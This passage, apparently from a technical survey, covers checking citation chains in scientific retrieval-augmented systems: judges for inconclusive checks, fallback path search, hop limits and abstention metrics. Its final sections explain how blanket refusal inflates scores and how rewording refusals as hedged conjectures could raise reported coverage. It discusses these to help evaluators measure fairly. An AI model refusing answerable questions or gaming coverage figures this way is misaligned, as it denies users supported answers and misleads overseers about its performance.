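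The design may explain the small gain, because removing a bad citation leaves the unsupported claim in the answer without a source. To repair the answer, the system has to rewrite or delete the claim.

*Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) reports a much larger effect from checking claims during writing. Better passage selection alone raised attribution precision from 0.52 to 0.58, while using an entailment model to guide the writing raised it to 0.82. If the scoring relies on a similar entailment model, some of that gain may come from producing text that the scoring method favors. Even so, both studies suggest that better passages aren't enough without control over what the model writes.

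### When a check is inconclusive

A failed check can mean that the claim is wrong, or only that the judge saw too little of the paper. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) handles this in two stages. A judge first compares the claim with the cited paper's abstract. If the abstract neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the system retrieves the full text and a second judge reads the two most relevant passages.

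The first stage settled 67% of cases. The full system had an F1 score of 86.7, compared with 82.2 for the best judge that used only abstracts. The test set had only 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four claims.

The choice of judge for each stage matters because models make different mistakes. On a separate set of 565 claims, GPT-5.4 labeled 33% of the supported claims inconclusive, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 34% of the inconclusive claims supported. Sadeghi and colleagues put GPT-5.4, the more cautious model, first because an inconclusive verdict at that stage only leads to a closer look.

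This design can fail when a paper's abstract omits its qualifiers. If P2's abstract doesn't mention the simulation, a judge could accept "runoff makes coastal water cloudy", and the system would never open the full text. For links in a chain, the system should also read the full text when an abstract seems to support a general or causal claim. That won't always be possible, since Sadeghi and colleagues could retrieve the full text of only 81% of the cited papers.

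### Looking for another route

When a link fails, a system can look for a different path. *An Interaction Language Model* (Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for research on molecular diffusion. It first searches a graph of 635 edges for a path. If it finds none, a small model proposes a chain, and software checks every step against the graph. If the chain fails, the system can widen the search or split the question at an intermediate concept suggested by a *referee*, a language model that judges whether chains are plausible. After a fixed number of attempts, the system stops and gives a reason.

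In a stress test of 66 queries, the referee's suggestions resolved fewer than 19% of the queries that received them. They often failed because the suggested concepts had few links themselves. Most of the remaining failures were chains that never reached the target, but 50 of the 66 queries had no valid chain, so many of these failures were correct refusals. More worryingly, all eight queries about rarely used concepts failed, although the graph contained a direct edge for each. Builders should test whether their search finds paths they know exist before they attribute failures to gaps in the literature.

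The referee was more useful for rejecting chains. With Claude Opus 4.7 as referee, the system correctly refused 29 of 31 queries that had no supported path, up from 26, but it passed only 29 of 36 queries with valid chains, down from 34. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### Choosing the limit

A hop limit involves the same trade-off. If it's too low, the system misses real connections, and if it's too high, it produces more unsupported ones. Sun and colleagues note in the HyGRAIL paper that, in discovery work, a false positive can waste experts' attention or laboratory resources, while a false negative can mean overlooking a promising discovery.

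Suppose a builder tests a system on questions that have 50 real connections in total. All the numbers here are invented. For hypothesis generation, the penalty is 5 points for missing a connection and 1 for asserting an unsupported one, because a scientist will examine each idea anyway. For clinical questions, the penalty is 1 point for a miss and 10 for an unsupported assertion, because someone might act on it.

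| Hop limit | Real connections missed | Unsupported connections asserted | Cost for hypotheses | Cost for clinical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0 | 210 | 42 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 151 | **40** |
| 3 | 18 | 4 | 94 | 58 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | **50** | 206 |
| 6 | 4 | 34 | 54 | 344 |

In the same system, the best limit is five hops for hypotheses and two for clinical questions. Raising the limit from four hops to five finds four more real connections but adds ten unsupported ones. The fifth hop is worthwhile only if missing a real connection is more than 2.5 times as harmful as asserting an unsupported one.

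Better checks that removed three-quarters of the unsupported connections without losing any real ones would raise the best clinical limit to three hops. A builder should therefore measure these counts with all the checks running, then choose the limit using one group of questions and test it on another.

A low limit doesn't make a chain safe to act on. The misleading chain behind the heart-rhythm drug described earlier had only two links.

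### Reporting abstentions

The stress test by Ganguly and colleagues also shows how refusals can inflate a score. Since 50 of the 66 queries called for a refusal, a system that refused everything would have scored 76%. The actual system scored 69.7% without a referee. A simpler version, which chose each step only from the one before it, scored 84.8%. It often failed to reach the target, and the test counted those failures as correct refusals.

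In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that even withholding answers at random lowers the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly. They recommend reporting *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Neither is clearly better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. Comparing systems fairly therefore requires adjusting them to the same coverage.

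For scientific chains, "wrong" can mean "unsupported". The table shows three invented systems on 100 questions, of which the papers can answer 60.

| | Refuses everything | Selective | Never refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: supported answer | 0 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Answerable: unsupported answer | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Answerable: needless refusal | 60 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
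| Unanswerable: correct refusal | 40 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Unsupported answers, of all questions | 0% | 9% | 52% |
| Coverage | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| Risk | undefined | 18% | 52% |

The system that refuses every question scores best when unsupported answers are measured as a share of all questions. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately makes its failure obvious. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does this with *dual accuracy*, which pairs the share of answerable questions answered correctly with the share of unanswerable questions refused. The system that always refuses would score 0% and 100%, and the selective one would score 70% and 85%.

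If a single number is necessary, one option is the score from *ActReview* (2026), which averages the answer rate on answerable questions with the refusal rate on unanswerable ones. A system that refuses every question scores 50%, as does one that never refuses. But the score counts any answer to an answerable question as a success, even an unsupported one, so it can't replace the risk figure.

Conjectures need to be counted separately. Otherwise, a system could raise its reported coverage by rewording each refusal as a sentence with "might" in it, without finding any more evidence.
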